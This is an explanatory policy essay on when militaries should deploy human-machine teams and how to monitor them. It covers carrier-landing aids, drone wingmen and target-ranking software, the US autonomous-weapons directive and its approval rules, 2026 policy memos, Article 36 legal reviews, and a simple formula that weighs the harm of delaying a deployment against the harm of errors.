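# When to deploy human-machine teams in the military, and how to monitor what the machines do

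## Human-machine teams and the decisions they require

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task, and the machine does more than carry out single instructions. Armed forces apply the term to flight software that helps a pilot land, drones that fly beside crewed aircraft, and programs that pick out possible targets in surveillance footage. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence department, traces military interest in these teams partly to the war in Ukraine, which consumes equipment very quickly, and partly to the hope that machines able to act on their own will keep working when communications fail, speed up operations and spare soldiers' lives. People stay on the team because AI-enabled systems still fail in surprising ways and enemies can fool them, and because many people still object to leaving deadly force to a machine.

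Officials who oversee human-machine teams have to decide when a team is fit for use and how to monitor what its machine does. Julie Obenauer Motley, a senior analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, raises both problems for policymakers in an undated Brookings commentary, *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*.

### Three cases

Motley's main example of a system already in use is MAGIC CARPET, which helps US Navy pilots land on aircraft carriers. A pilot on approach has to control the glide slope (the angle of descent towards the deck), the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the line-up with the landing area, and correcting one normally upsets the others. The software separates them, so a change to one requires less adjustment of the others (Air Force Times, 2025). According to AOPA, the American association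 of aircraft owners and pilots, a pilot who drifts low pulls back on the stick until the aircraft is aligned again, then lets go, while the autothrottle and flight controls compensate. People AOPA interviewed said that the number of corrections in the last stretch falls from 200 to 300 to about 20 on first use, and to fewer than 10 with practice.

Air forces call an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one a "loyal wingman". The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) describes a version in which a pilot assigns tasks to a handful of relatively cheap drones, which fly ahead to jam the enemy, gather intelligence, strike, or draw fire and so expose air defences. Seven countries, among them the United States, China and Russia, had at least one active loyal wingman programme in August 2023. In October 2023, AI software flew the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American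 drone, alongside crewed aircraft, according to Rickli and colleagues.

In the last case, the machine is software without a robot body. It finds and ranks possible targets, and a staff officer decides which to pursue. Project Maven, a programme of the US Department of Defense (which the present administration also calls the Department of War), does part of this work. It detects, tags and traces objects or people of interest in imagery and other intelligence, so that analysts know where to look first. The Atlantic Council wants the department's definition of teaming to include this kind of software, arguing that most interactions between people and AI involve no robot.

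### Tool or teammate

Whether all three are teams depends on the test used. Motley reports two from the research literature. Under the first, which is about reasoning, a machine is a teammate if it draws inferences and new insights from information, finds evidence that bears on people's assumptions, debates whether a claim holds, proposes solutions to loosely defined problems and takes part in decisions. Under the second, a teammate pursues the same goals as the people it works with, can change the situation, and coordinates its actions with theirs, whereas tools "handle inputs, not goals; require direct instruction for action; only complete assigned functions."

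The tests sort the cases differently. Target-ranking software partly passes the reasoning test because it draws inferences and finds relevant information, but it changes nothing on the battlefield until an officer acts on its list. A drone wingman acts and coordinates, yet it may never debate anything with the pilot. MAGIC CARPET does badly on both tests, although Motley presents it as human-machine teaming. It moves the aircraft's controls constantly, but in response to the pilot's stick, and it proposes nothing. Motley concedes that the available definitions "are likely to leave the policymaker wanting."

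Rickli and colleagues prefer a scale that runs from tool through collaborator to teammate. They place Maven between tool and collaborator because the software cannot take over or reassign tasks as circumstances change. They place the loyal wingman further along, but still short of teammate. In their view, a full teammate would communicate in both directions, accept a shifting division of labour and share with its human partners a mental model of the task and of each other's intentions. They found no operational system that met this standard. That finding rests on the AI of early 2024 and needs rechecking as models improve, but their complaint that the term "teaming" is used loosely does not depend on it. The British defence ministry describes teaming as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. That description would cover many arrangements, including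 an operator who flies a drone with image-recognition software and passes what it finds to the artillery.

The conference slides *Explainable AI, Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming* (Steinberg, 2019) make a less demanding comparison, between human-machine teaming and work with animals. A falcon has one narrow skill, while a working dog picks up many human cues but still has few skills. Steinberg remarks that in falconry the human believes trust is mutual, which is a fair warning about machines as well.

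The warning leads to an objection to the word "team" itself, which among people implies common motives and duties towards one another. Ladetto, in his preface to the Swiss study, doubts that anyone can expect solidarity from a machine and considers whether "interaction" or "use" would be a better word. Some of the scholars whom Rickli and colleagues cite would drop the human vocabulary altogether; one article on the legal responsibility of commanders is titled "A Weapon Is No Subordinate". The practical worry is that talk of teammates may make responsibility look shared when only the soldier has duties and can answer for neglecting them. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) adds the political objection that teaming requires machine autonomy and then serves to legitimise further automation of weapons.

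There are two replies to this objection. The first comes from a human-factors specialist interviewed by Rickli and Mantellassi, who thought that machines differ too much from people to be judged by the standard of human teamwork. If so, engineers can use the word "team" without implying everything it means for people. The second is that calling machines tools is also misleading. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, observes that American and British military writing places the machine beneath the person. She argues that the capacity to decide and act emerges from the interaction between them. The officer with the ranked list, for example, chooses from options that software has already filtered. The objection is still right about duties and motives, but officials can accept that and keep the term, since "teaming" can describe how people and machines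 divide work without settling who answers for the result.

### Loops, weapon categories and decision support

Arguments about control use separate terms, based on the loop of decisions from finding a target to striking it. A human *in the loop* must start each action, as when an operator approves every strike by a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts and a person can stop it. For example, a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless the operator intervenes, and the operator may have only seconds to do so. With a human *off the loop*, or *out of the loop*, the machine identifies, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight, as a munition would if it searched for and attacked targets on its own beyond radio contact.

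US policy classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, and the Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons bases its approval rules on that classification. A *semi-autonomous system*, such as a missile that homes on the aircraft a pilot has chosen, engages only targets, or kinds of target, that a person has selected. An *autonomous weapon system*, such as a munition that searches an area and attacks any radar it detects, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. An *operator-supervised system*, such as the ship's gun, is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can watch it and halt an engagement.

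The two vocabularies overlap but do not match. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that release force without human approval in the final stage of an attack. In American terms, such a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picked the target and the software only guided the munition to it, and autonomous if the software picked the target. A lack of human approval in the final stage does not determine which category applies.

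A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends options for a person who decides. It is not a weapon, so it falls outside all three categories even when its output leads to a strike. Bode distinguishes between descriptive uses, such as combining data from many sensors in one display, predictive uses, such as forecasting from past patterns, and prescriptive uses, such as advising a course of action. A target list ranked by what an officer should pursue first is prescriptive. The officer is in the loop by design, but Bode warns that a person in that position can be there only for reassurance, with no real effect on the decision.

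None of these terms measures teaming, because a machine can act on its own without being part of a team. Some fighter aircraft carry a system that detects an imminent crash into the ground, warns the pilot, takes the controls if the pilot does not respond, and returns them once the aircraft is on a safe path. While it has the controls, it commands the aircraft completely and shares the task with nobody. According to the US Naval Institute, an automated system first landed an aircraft on a carrier at sea in 1957. Such systems work in bad weather but cannot land jets quickly enough. MAGIC CARPET, by contrast, leaves the pilot flying and takes over only the coordination of the controls, so it involves less autonomy and more shared work.

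PNNL (2021), a US national laboratory, likewise treats drones and self-driving cars as useful but not as teammates on their own; a true teammate also reduces the effort people spend managing it. Rickli and colleagues treat advanced autonomy as a condition of full teaming, but a machine can be autonomous without being a teammate. For an official, the degree of autonomy affects which approval rules apply, and the amount of shared work determines how far tests have to include the people as well as the machine.

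### Motley's argument

Motley expects policymakers to face more and more questions about when to deploy human-machine teams and how to monitor them, and she thinks they lack the means to answer. The AI behind these teams is advancing rapidly, but the methods for testing it and explaining its decisions are far less mature.

She finds no agreed standard for what kind of testing is needed or how much is enough. A system that is 90% accurate overall can still fail every time under certain conditions. Testing each member separately does not show how the team will perform, because people and machines behave differently together, and a system that keeps learning can change until its earlier test results no longer apply. She is also concerned that people who cannot learn why a machine erred will hesitate to rely on it and may be unable to prevent the same error next time. She does not oppose deploying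 human-machine teams, which she expects to be crucial in future wars, but she wants governments to fund testing and explanation at the same pace as the teams, partly because a serious failure would set the whole capability back.

More recent work supports much of the diagnosis. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), prepared for an international summit in Seoul, notes that specialists have discussed testing algorithms at length but testing human-machine teams much less. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still lists explainability and scalable benchmarks among the field's main difficulties. The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) shows how rarely researchers test their explanations on the people meant to benefit from them. Official guidance has moved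 closer to Motley's position. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, includes human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (reliance that matches what the system can do) among the areas testers must cover to avoid costly rework.

However, she says little about who should approve a system, what it has to outperform, or who may switch it off. Better tests and clearer explanations would inform these decisions, but people would still have to make them.

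### What each decision consists of

Before approving a deployment, someone has to decide what task the system will perform, in what setting, what evidence is needed, what alternative to compare it with, and who must sign the approval. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions for which a system has passed its tests and received approval, including the task, the setting, and limits on weather, targets and duration. The *deployment threshold* is the evidence and conditions required before the system can be deployed.

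MAGIC CARPET is an easy case for most of these parts. The task was the final approach, and the setting was an F/A-18 fighter above a carrier deck. The evidence came in stages. NAVAIR's *First sea trials completed for MAGIC CARPET* reports that test pilots first used the software at sea in April 2015. USNI News' *Navy Brings ‘Precision Landing Mode’ Carrier Landing Assist Tool* (2021), which uses the software's later name, reports that a fleet squadron had it in 2017 and that newly qualified pilots made their first carrier landings in the Super Hornet with it in early 2021. Their commanding officer called the first day by far the best performance he had seen from students. That is one officer's impression, but he had a clear alternative for comparison because he had overseen earlier students who landed without the aid. Each new group of pilots also received the software after more experienced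 pilots had used it.

The other two cases are harder in nearly every respect. A wingman drone's success as a decoy does not show that it can choose what to strike, so approval for one task should not carry over to the other. An enemy will also try to deceive it. With target-ranking software, even the basis for comparison is disputable. Officials could compare it with the same staff working by hand, a larger staff, or a slower operation, and their choice may change the verdict. Evidence is also scarcer, because a wrongly ranked target may never be discovered, whereas a bad carrier landing is obvious at once. The signature matters most where evidence is thin, because whoever signs accepts the remaining risk on behalf of people who had no say.

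Deployment can also erode the skills people would need to work without the machine. Air Force Times reported in September 2025 that the Navy no longer required student pilots to land on a carrier to earn their wings. The War Zone adds that a few students still do so, and that the Navy believes virtual training and automated landing aids such as MAGIC CARPET have fundamentally changed how it trains. If fewer pilots practise unaided landings, it becomes harder each year to return to them, and therefore harder to reverse an approval that once looked easy to reverse.

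Monitoring requires decisions about who watches, what they can see, how fast they can act, what the system records, and who can withdraw it. A pilot using MAGIC CARPET watches one aircraft from inside it and feels what it does. The same pilot in charge of several wingmen must also fly their own aircraft, and depends on a data link that Rickli and colleagues expect electronic warfare to disrupt. The staff officer may have more time but a narrower view, because a ranked list shows only the candidates the software put forward. Unless the system also records the candidates it rejected, nobody can later check whether it missed something.

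People at different levels often have different powers to stop a machine. An operator may be able to halt one attack, a commander to ground one unit's drones, and a ministry to end the programme. An officer who repeatedly rejects bad recommendations may have no authority to withdraw the software, and the official who has that authority may never learn how often the officer overruled it.

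## Who approves deployment, and on what conditions

In the United States, who approves a human-machine team depends on what the machine does. With some exceptions, three senior Pentagon officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. Each service buys and approves other equipment through its ordinary process. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets this division.

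The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use. It does not cover cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. So it does not cover an unarmed drone that only scouts ahead of a fighter, however independently the drone flies.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon system needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can block it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding decision.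 A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff supports these officials and, on request, advises a military service on whether its weapon needs the review.

Formal development begins at "Milestone B", when full engineering work starts, for a large programme, and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, however the department acquired it, and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A service can therefore explore an idea for years without senior review, but calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from review if the service uses it in operations.

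Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

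The exemptions for supervised weapons apply only when the targets are equipment, so a supervised gun that selects people needs the full review. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. Department guidance must require programmes to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption unless the senior officials approve.

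For weapons that do need the review, the officials look mainly at designs and plans before development, and at results before fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate check |
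| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in setting, data and use |
| Correction | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
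| Operators | No separate check | Training is available, and the controls are understandable and show how to switch functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At both points, the officials also check the weapon against the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The fielding list has no separate item for risks to bystanders or for limits of time and area. Reviewers would have to judge those through the test results, the legal review and the directive's general policy, which does include such limits.

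The table contains no numbers because the directive has none. Testing must meet a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or things that commanders did not intend to target. Developers must reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify. However, it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so its drafters evidently expected numbers to exist.

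An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. That may be easy to judge for a missile with a fixed seeker, but it is harder for a drone whose image-recognition software is updated every month. Each version may differ only slightly from the last, while the tenth differs a great deal from the one that officials approved. The directive has no measure of "substantially", so a service that makes many small changes has to decide for itself when to seek another review.

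In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in these decisions may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or list conditions for granting one. The waiver applies to the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but the duties to test a weapon and review its legality also appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply under a waiver. Congress has asked for reports on waivers.

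### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. It neither requires a person to approve each strike nor prohibits any category of autonomous weapon.

People can exercise judgment before a weapon selects a target. Suppose a commander launches a missile that will search a stretch of sea for an hour and attack a certain type of warship. If the commander knows what other ships are in the area and how often the missile confuses them with its target, they have exercised much of their judgment before launch. A commander without that knowledge has exercised far less, even though the weapon and its controls are the same. Reviewers therefore have to examine doctrine and training as well as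 hardware.

The vagueness is deliberate. Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of human judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. A rule that a person must approve every shot would make sense for a planned strike on a building, but it would disable a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles.

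But the phrase does not establish how recent the commander's information must be, how many weapons one person may supervise, what an operator must know about the software's errors, or whether a decision made several hours before a strike still counts. Two officials could apply the standard honestly to the same file and reach opposite conclusions. The directive's more specific requirements, such as limits on time and area and a clear way to deactivate functions, are easier to check. Officials could make the standard easier to check by writing down, for each weapon, which decisions a person makes, with what information and how long before the strike, though the directive does not require them to do so.

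### Three systems on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose a gun defends a staffed base against drones. Once switched on, it picks out incoming drones and fires at them, while an operator at a console can stop it. The gun is an autonomous weapon system because nobody chooses each target, but it is exempt from senior review because it has a supervisor, fires at equipment, and protects the people on the base from attacks that leave little time to respond. The service that owns it can approve it through normal channels.

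Small changes would remove the gun's exemption. It would need senior review if no operator could stop it, if it guarded a depot with nobody inside, or if soldiers took it forward to fire at the people launching the drones. The operator must also have enough time to press the stop button and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemption may not cover firing at a single slow drone taking photographs, which is hard to describe as a fast or massed attack, although spying is one of the worries about drones over American bases. A jammer could run without a supervisor and stay exempt.

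A drone might search a set area for military vehicles and dive on the ones it finds, after an operator has chosen the area, the period and the type of vehicle. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if a person has selected the individual targets or the specific group of targets it engages, though people often use the term for weapons that engage a selected kind of target too. The operator would have to select a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank. The drone is therefore choosing its own targets. Because it attacks with explosives and isn't defending anything, it needs senior review before development and again before fielding.

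The same aircraft could avoid the review if an operator marked one convoy and the software only tracked it and guided the final dive. A drone built to work in both ways would still need approval. The status of a drone that can hunt alone, but whose owner never intends to use it that way, is less clear because the directive classifies weapons by intended use. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision to attack. A change of policy could make such a weapon autonomous overnight, and the main protection is the rule that commanders must get approval first.

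Tan also describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group. If they may, a semi-autonomous weapon would do much of what the vehicle-hunting drone does without the review that drone requires.

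Software that ranks targets for a staff officer does not need senior review. If it is a separate program, the directive does not apply, because the program is not a weapon system. If it is part of a weapon system, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly allows software to point out possible targets and prioritise those an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, but their software, unlike a separate program, must meet the directive's requirements for testing, understandable controls and legal review.

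This result depends on treating the officer as the person who selects the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An officer who examines the evidence behind each entry on a list clearly does that, but one who accepts 50 entries in an hour may only be confirming what the software has identified. The classification would be the same in both cases. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV). That may be correct under the directive's definitions, but it doesn't show how much of the selecting the officer does.

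### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year afterwards. The deadline fell in early September, but by early December no updated text appeared to be public, so the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can read. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it. According to the Bloomberg report, the department had already approved new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure.

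NSPM-11 gives only general guidance on what the update should contain. The updated directive must respect the chain of command, keep pace with AI and agree with the memorandum's four aims. In practice, these mean using AI faster ("adoption"), adapting commercial products ("adaptation"), making sure that systems work and stay under control ("assurance"), and keeping commanders responsible for lawful use ("accountability"). The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it is unclear from the text whether that standard will survive. Someone drafting the update could cite the memorandum to support removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" or making testing stricter.

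The assurance aim covers more systems than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, including target-ranking software. All of these systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. For ranking software, monitoring would mean checking that the program was running and finding out what was actually at the places it recommended. But the memorandum does not name an official who must approve ranking software before use, or specify how much evidence that official would need.

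NSPM-11 left much of the detail to other documents. Within 90 days, officials had to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Within 120 days, the department and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, validation and verification (*TEV&V*), the work of checking whether a system meets its specification and does what its users need. NSPM-11 also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it, and replaces the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security.

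The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The restriction on changes helps whoever approves a deployment, because a supplier cannot quietly replace the software that passed the tests. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault in a system also cannot switch it off without approval, so commanders need their own way to do so, and suppliers need a quick way to warn them. These internal arrangements are more important because the memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability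 within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

### Widening the definition or tightening it

The pending update has started an argument about whether to close the gap for targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the important decision increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They point to Ukraine, where drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides and a shared software system called Delta connects around 400 types of drone.

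Bondar and Mande are right that the existing definition of an autonomous weapon system is based on function. A program that selects targets and orders weapons to fire, with no further human decision, performs that function even though the explosive is somewhere else. Without a clear rule, a service could present each drone as semi-autonomous because it was given a target, even though another machine chose that target.

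The proposal is less clear about software that only ranks targets. Its formal definition covers an agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude ranking software that waits for an officer's decision. But Bondar and Mande also include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would cover the ranking software and perhaps also a tool that assigns fuel to bombers. The directive could cover such programs without requiring senior review of them all, and CSIS does not explain which would need it. If they all did, three officials would face a long queue of software, much of it changing every few weeks, and might approve it with little scrutiny.

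Tan would keep the directive's structure but have the department clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and how it classifies AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The first change would help with the scattered tanks. The second might help with targeting software, but only if the department also used the classification to assign duties. Tan and CSIS disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Tan also expects autonomy to move from single weapons into networks of connected systems.

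The three examples suggest an approach between these positions. Software that can send a weapon against a target without a human decision should face the same senior review as the vehicle-hunting drone. Software that recommends targets to a person could remain outside that review but still have a named approver, realistic tests and a written explanation of why it counts as advice. The directive already calls for that kind of written determination for exempt weapons. Extending it to targeting software would add some work without sending every update to senior Pentagon officials. It would also require someone to reconsider whether the software still counts as advice if the officer's role shrinks.

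### Legal reviews and the British alternative

Lawyers separately review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article obliges states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Approval does not make every future strike lawful, so a commander must still judge whether each target is legitimate and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

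The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including weapons exempt from senior review. The department's general counsel helps coordinate the review of weapons that go to the senior officials.

AI makes this work more dependent on test results. A rifle behaves much the same everywhere, but software that distinguishes tanks from tractors in a desert may confuse them in snow. Lawyers cannot decide whether forces can direct such a weapon at military targets without knowing how often it makes mistakes where it will be used. Legal approval, like technical approval, therefore needs an operating envelope. Retraining the software can undermine both approvals. Lawyers also disagree about whether a program that only advises a commander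 is a "means or method of warfare", so Article 36 does not reliably close the gap that the American flowchart leaves.

JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rulebook on dependable AI, was published in November 2024 and applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Uses with higher assessed ethical risk need more senior approval, and the most serious cases go to ministers. Because Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, new weapons also need a review under Article 36 of that treaty.

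Target-ranking software would need an assessment under the British approach because it is AI and could contribute to serious harm, but it avoids senior review under the American Directive 3000.09 because a person selects the target. The British rule is harder to avoid by relabelling a system. However, it depends entirely on the risk rating, and the team that proposes a system has a reason to rate it low. The directive gives that team less room to avoid scrutiny of a vehicle-hunting drone, which needs the same three approvals however confident its designers are.

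### The case for speed

Each of these checks takes time, and forces may suffer losses while they wait. An approval system can also add to the danger if its rules are unclear. Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important American bases exposed to drones.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with a memo dated 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memo is also meant to cut the time for approving tested systems to connect to military networks from months to days or weeks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals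 when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and must use relevant test results and approvals from other organisations. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who has waited 30 days for a response must notify the secretary's office.

Legal reviews of counter-drone systems should generally finish within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need, according to a release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be plenty of time for a familiar jammer, but for a gun with new target-recognition software, the deadline's effect depends on what counts as necessary information. If lawyers can insist on error rates for the base in question, the deadline pushes testers to produce them early;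 otherwise, it pushes lawyers to approve the gun without them. The release adds that the memo it describes doesn't change the rules on operational use of counter-drone systems.

Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November. Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the department's counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews now reach the general counsel's office through that task force's legal adviser. Forwarding the reviews does not give the adviser authority to decide them, but they now pass through an organisation whose purpose is to field counter-drone systems quickly.

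The memo requires a signed reason for each refusal, which corrects an incentive to refuse. Officials rarely get blamed for an attack that a system they refused might have stopped, but they may get blamed for an accident involving one they approved. The requirement could also overcorrect. No matching duty to explain an approval appears in the published accounts, and without one, an unsure official would find it easier to say yes. Requiring a short signed reason for both decisions would remove the imbalance and take little time.

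The supervised gun and the jammer are exempt from the senior review, so it is not the main obstacle here either. The memo targets radio frequencies, network permissions, and repeated safety and legal reviews. Much of the delay in fielding defensive systems could therefore disappear without any change to the rules for a drone that searches for and attacks vehicles.

Hegseth has more ambitious plans for autonomous weapons in general. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to create the command, ties investment to results in competitions, exercises and combat. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders want the command to begin initial operations by 1 October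 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but the leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not act.

Competitions and exercises give officials better evidence than a company's marketing material, and they can take place before fielding. Combat provides still more realistic evidence, but only after someone has approved the weapon for combat, so it can support a decision to expand use but cannot justify the first approval. Investment may also follow successes that are easy to count, such as vehicles destroyed, while mistakes go undiscovered.

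The new command is meant to have "service-like authorities", so it might develop weapons as well as use them. Directive 3000.09 already gives the commander of US Special Operations Command, which is in the same position, the same duties as the heads of the services, including submitting autonomous weapons for senior review. An updated directive could treat the new command in the same way. Otherwise, the people under most pressure to field autonomous weapons might also decide which weapons need outside approval.

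### Weighing delay against error

Neither "safe enough" nor "urgent" is a complete reason for a decision. The deployment threshold should come from comparing the expected harm of fielding now, fielding with limits, and waiting. For the base-defence gun, the comparison over a given month is simple to write down. Fielding now causes less harm than waiting if

*a × r × L > f × C*

Here *a* is the number of drone attacks a month, *r* is how much the gun reduces the chance that an attack does damage, and *L* is the harm from a damaging attack. *f* is how many times a month the gun fires at something it should not, and *C* is the average harm when it does.

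To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose a base faces 10 attacks a month and the gun cuts each attack's chance of causing damage from 10% to 2%. The gun then prevents 0.8 damaging attacks a month. Suppose a wrongful engagement is 40 times as bad as a damaging attack, because the gun might hit an aircraft with people aboard. Fielding the gun is then worthwhile only if it makes fewer than 0.02 such mistakes a month, or about one every four years. If the base faces only one attack a month, the limit becomes about one mistake in 42 years. The same test results could therefore justify fielding the gun at a base that is attacked often but not at one that is rarely attacked.

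Restrictions on how a machine is used can change whether it should be deployed. Suppose the gun would make one wrongful engagement every 20 months. On the numbers for the busy base, fielding it without restrictions would be worse than waiting, because its mistakes would do two and a half times as much harm as it prevents. If the base forbids it to fire towards flight paths, and this halves its benefit but cuts its mistakes by nine-tenths, it would prevent twice as much harm as it causes. Restricted use is then the best of the three options, but people would miss it if they debated only whether to field the gun without restrictions or wait.

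Supporters of speed need *a*, *r* and *L* to be large. The inspector general's finding shows that bases were exposed, but not how many damaging attacks occurred or how many of them a particular system would have stopped. Supporters of caution need *f* or *C* to be large, and their evidence has similar gaps. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, border officers near El Paso used a military laser in February 2026 against what they took to be drug cartel drones, but the targets were metallic party balloons. Aviation authorities temporarily closed the airspace around the city's airport soon afterwards. The incident shows that people with new counter-drone weapons can misidentify targets over American soil, but the mistake was apparently human, and one incident cannot give an error rate.

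The formula also leaves out what people learn during a delay. Waiting can reduce *f* for the whole life of the gun if engineers use the time to test it and fix what they find. If the file is only waiting for approval, the base remains exposed and the gun gets no safer. Such exposure without any gain in safety is the best argument for the counter-drone memo, and it applies to paperwork much more than to testing. An official who asks for three more months should be able to name the test planned for that time and the result that would change the decision.

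Weapons for a future war are harder to assess. A vehicle-hunting drone prevents few losses in peacetime, so the harm from a six-month delay depends heavily on the chance that war begins in those months or soon after. It also depends on whether the drone would make a difference. CSIS argues that delay is also harmful because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But in the same paper, CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems and also maintains that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. If the second statement is correct, the United States is less far behind than the first implies. In any case, the experiments in training and exercises that CSIS proposes would not count as fielding under the directive, so they need not wait for fielding approval.

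Officials deciding whether to approve ranking software also have to consider how many more strikes it makes possible. If the software halves the share of mistaken targets but lets a staff approve three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half. Supporters could argue that the additional strikes shorten the war and save lives overall, and critics that they mostly add destruction. Tests of the software cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how commanders use the extra speed.

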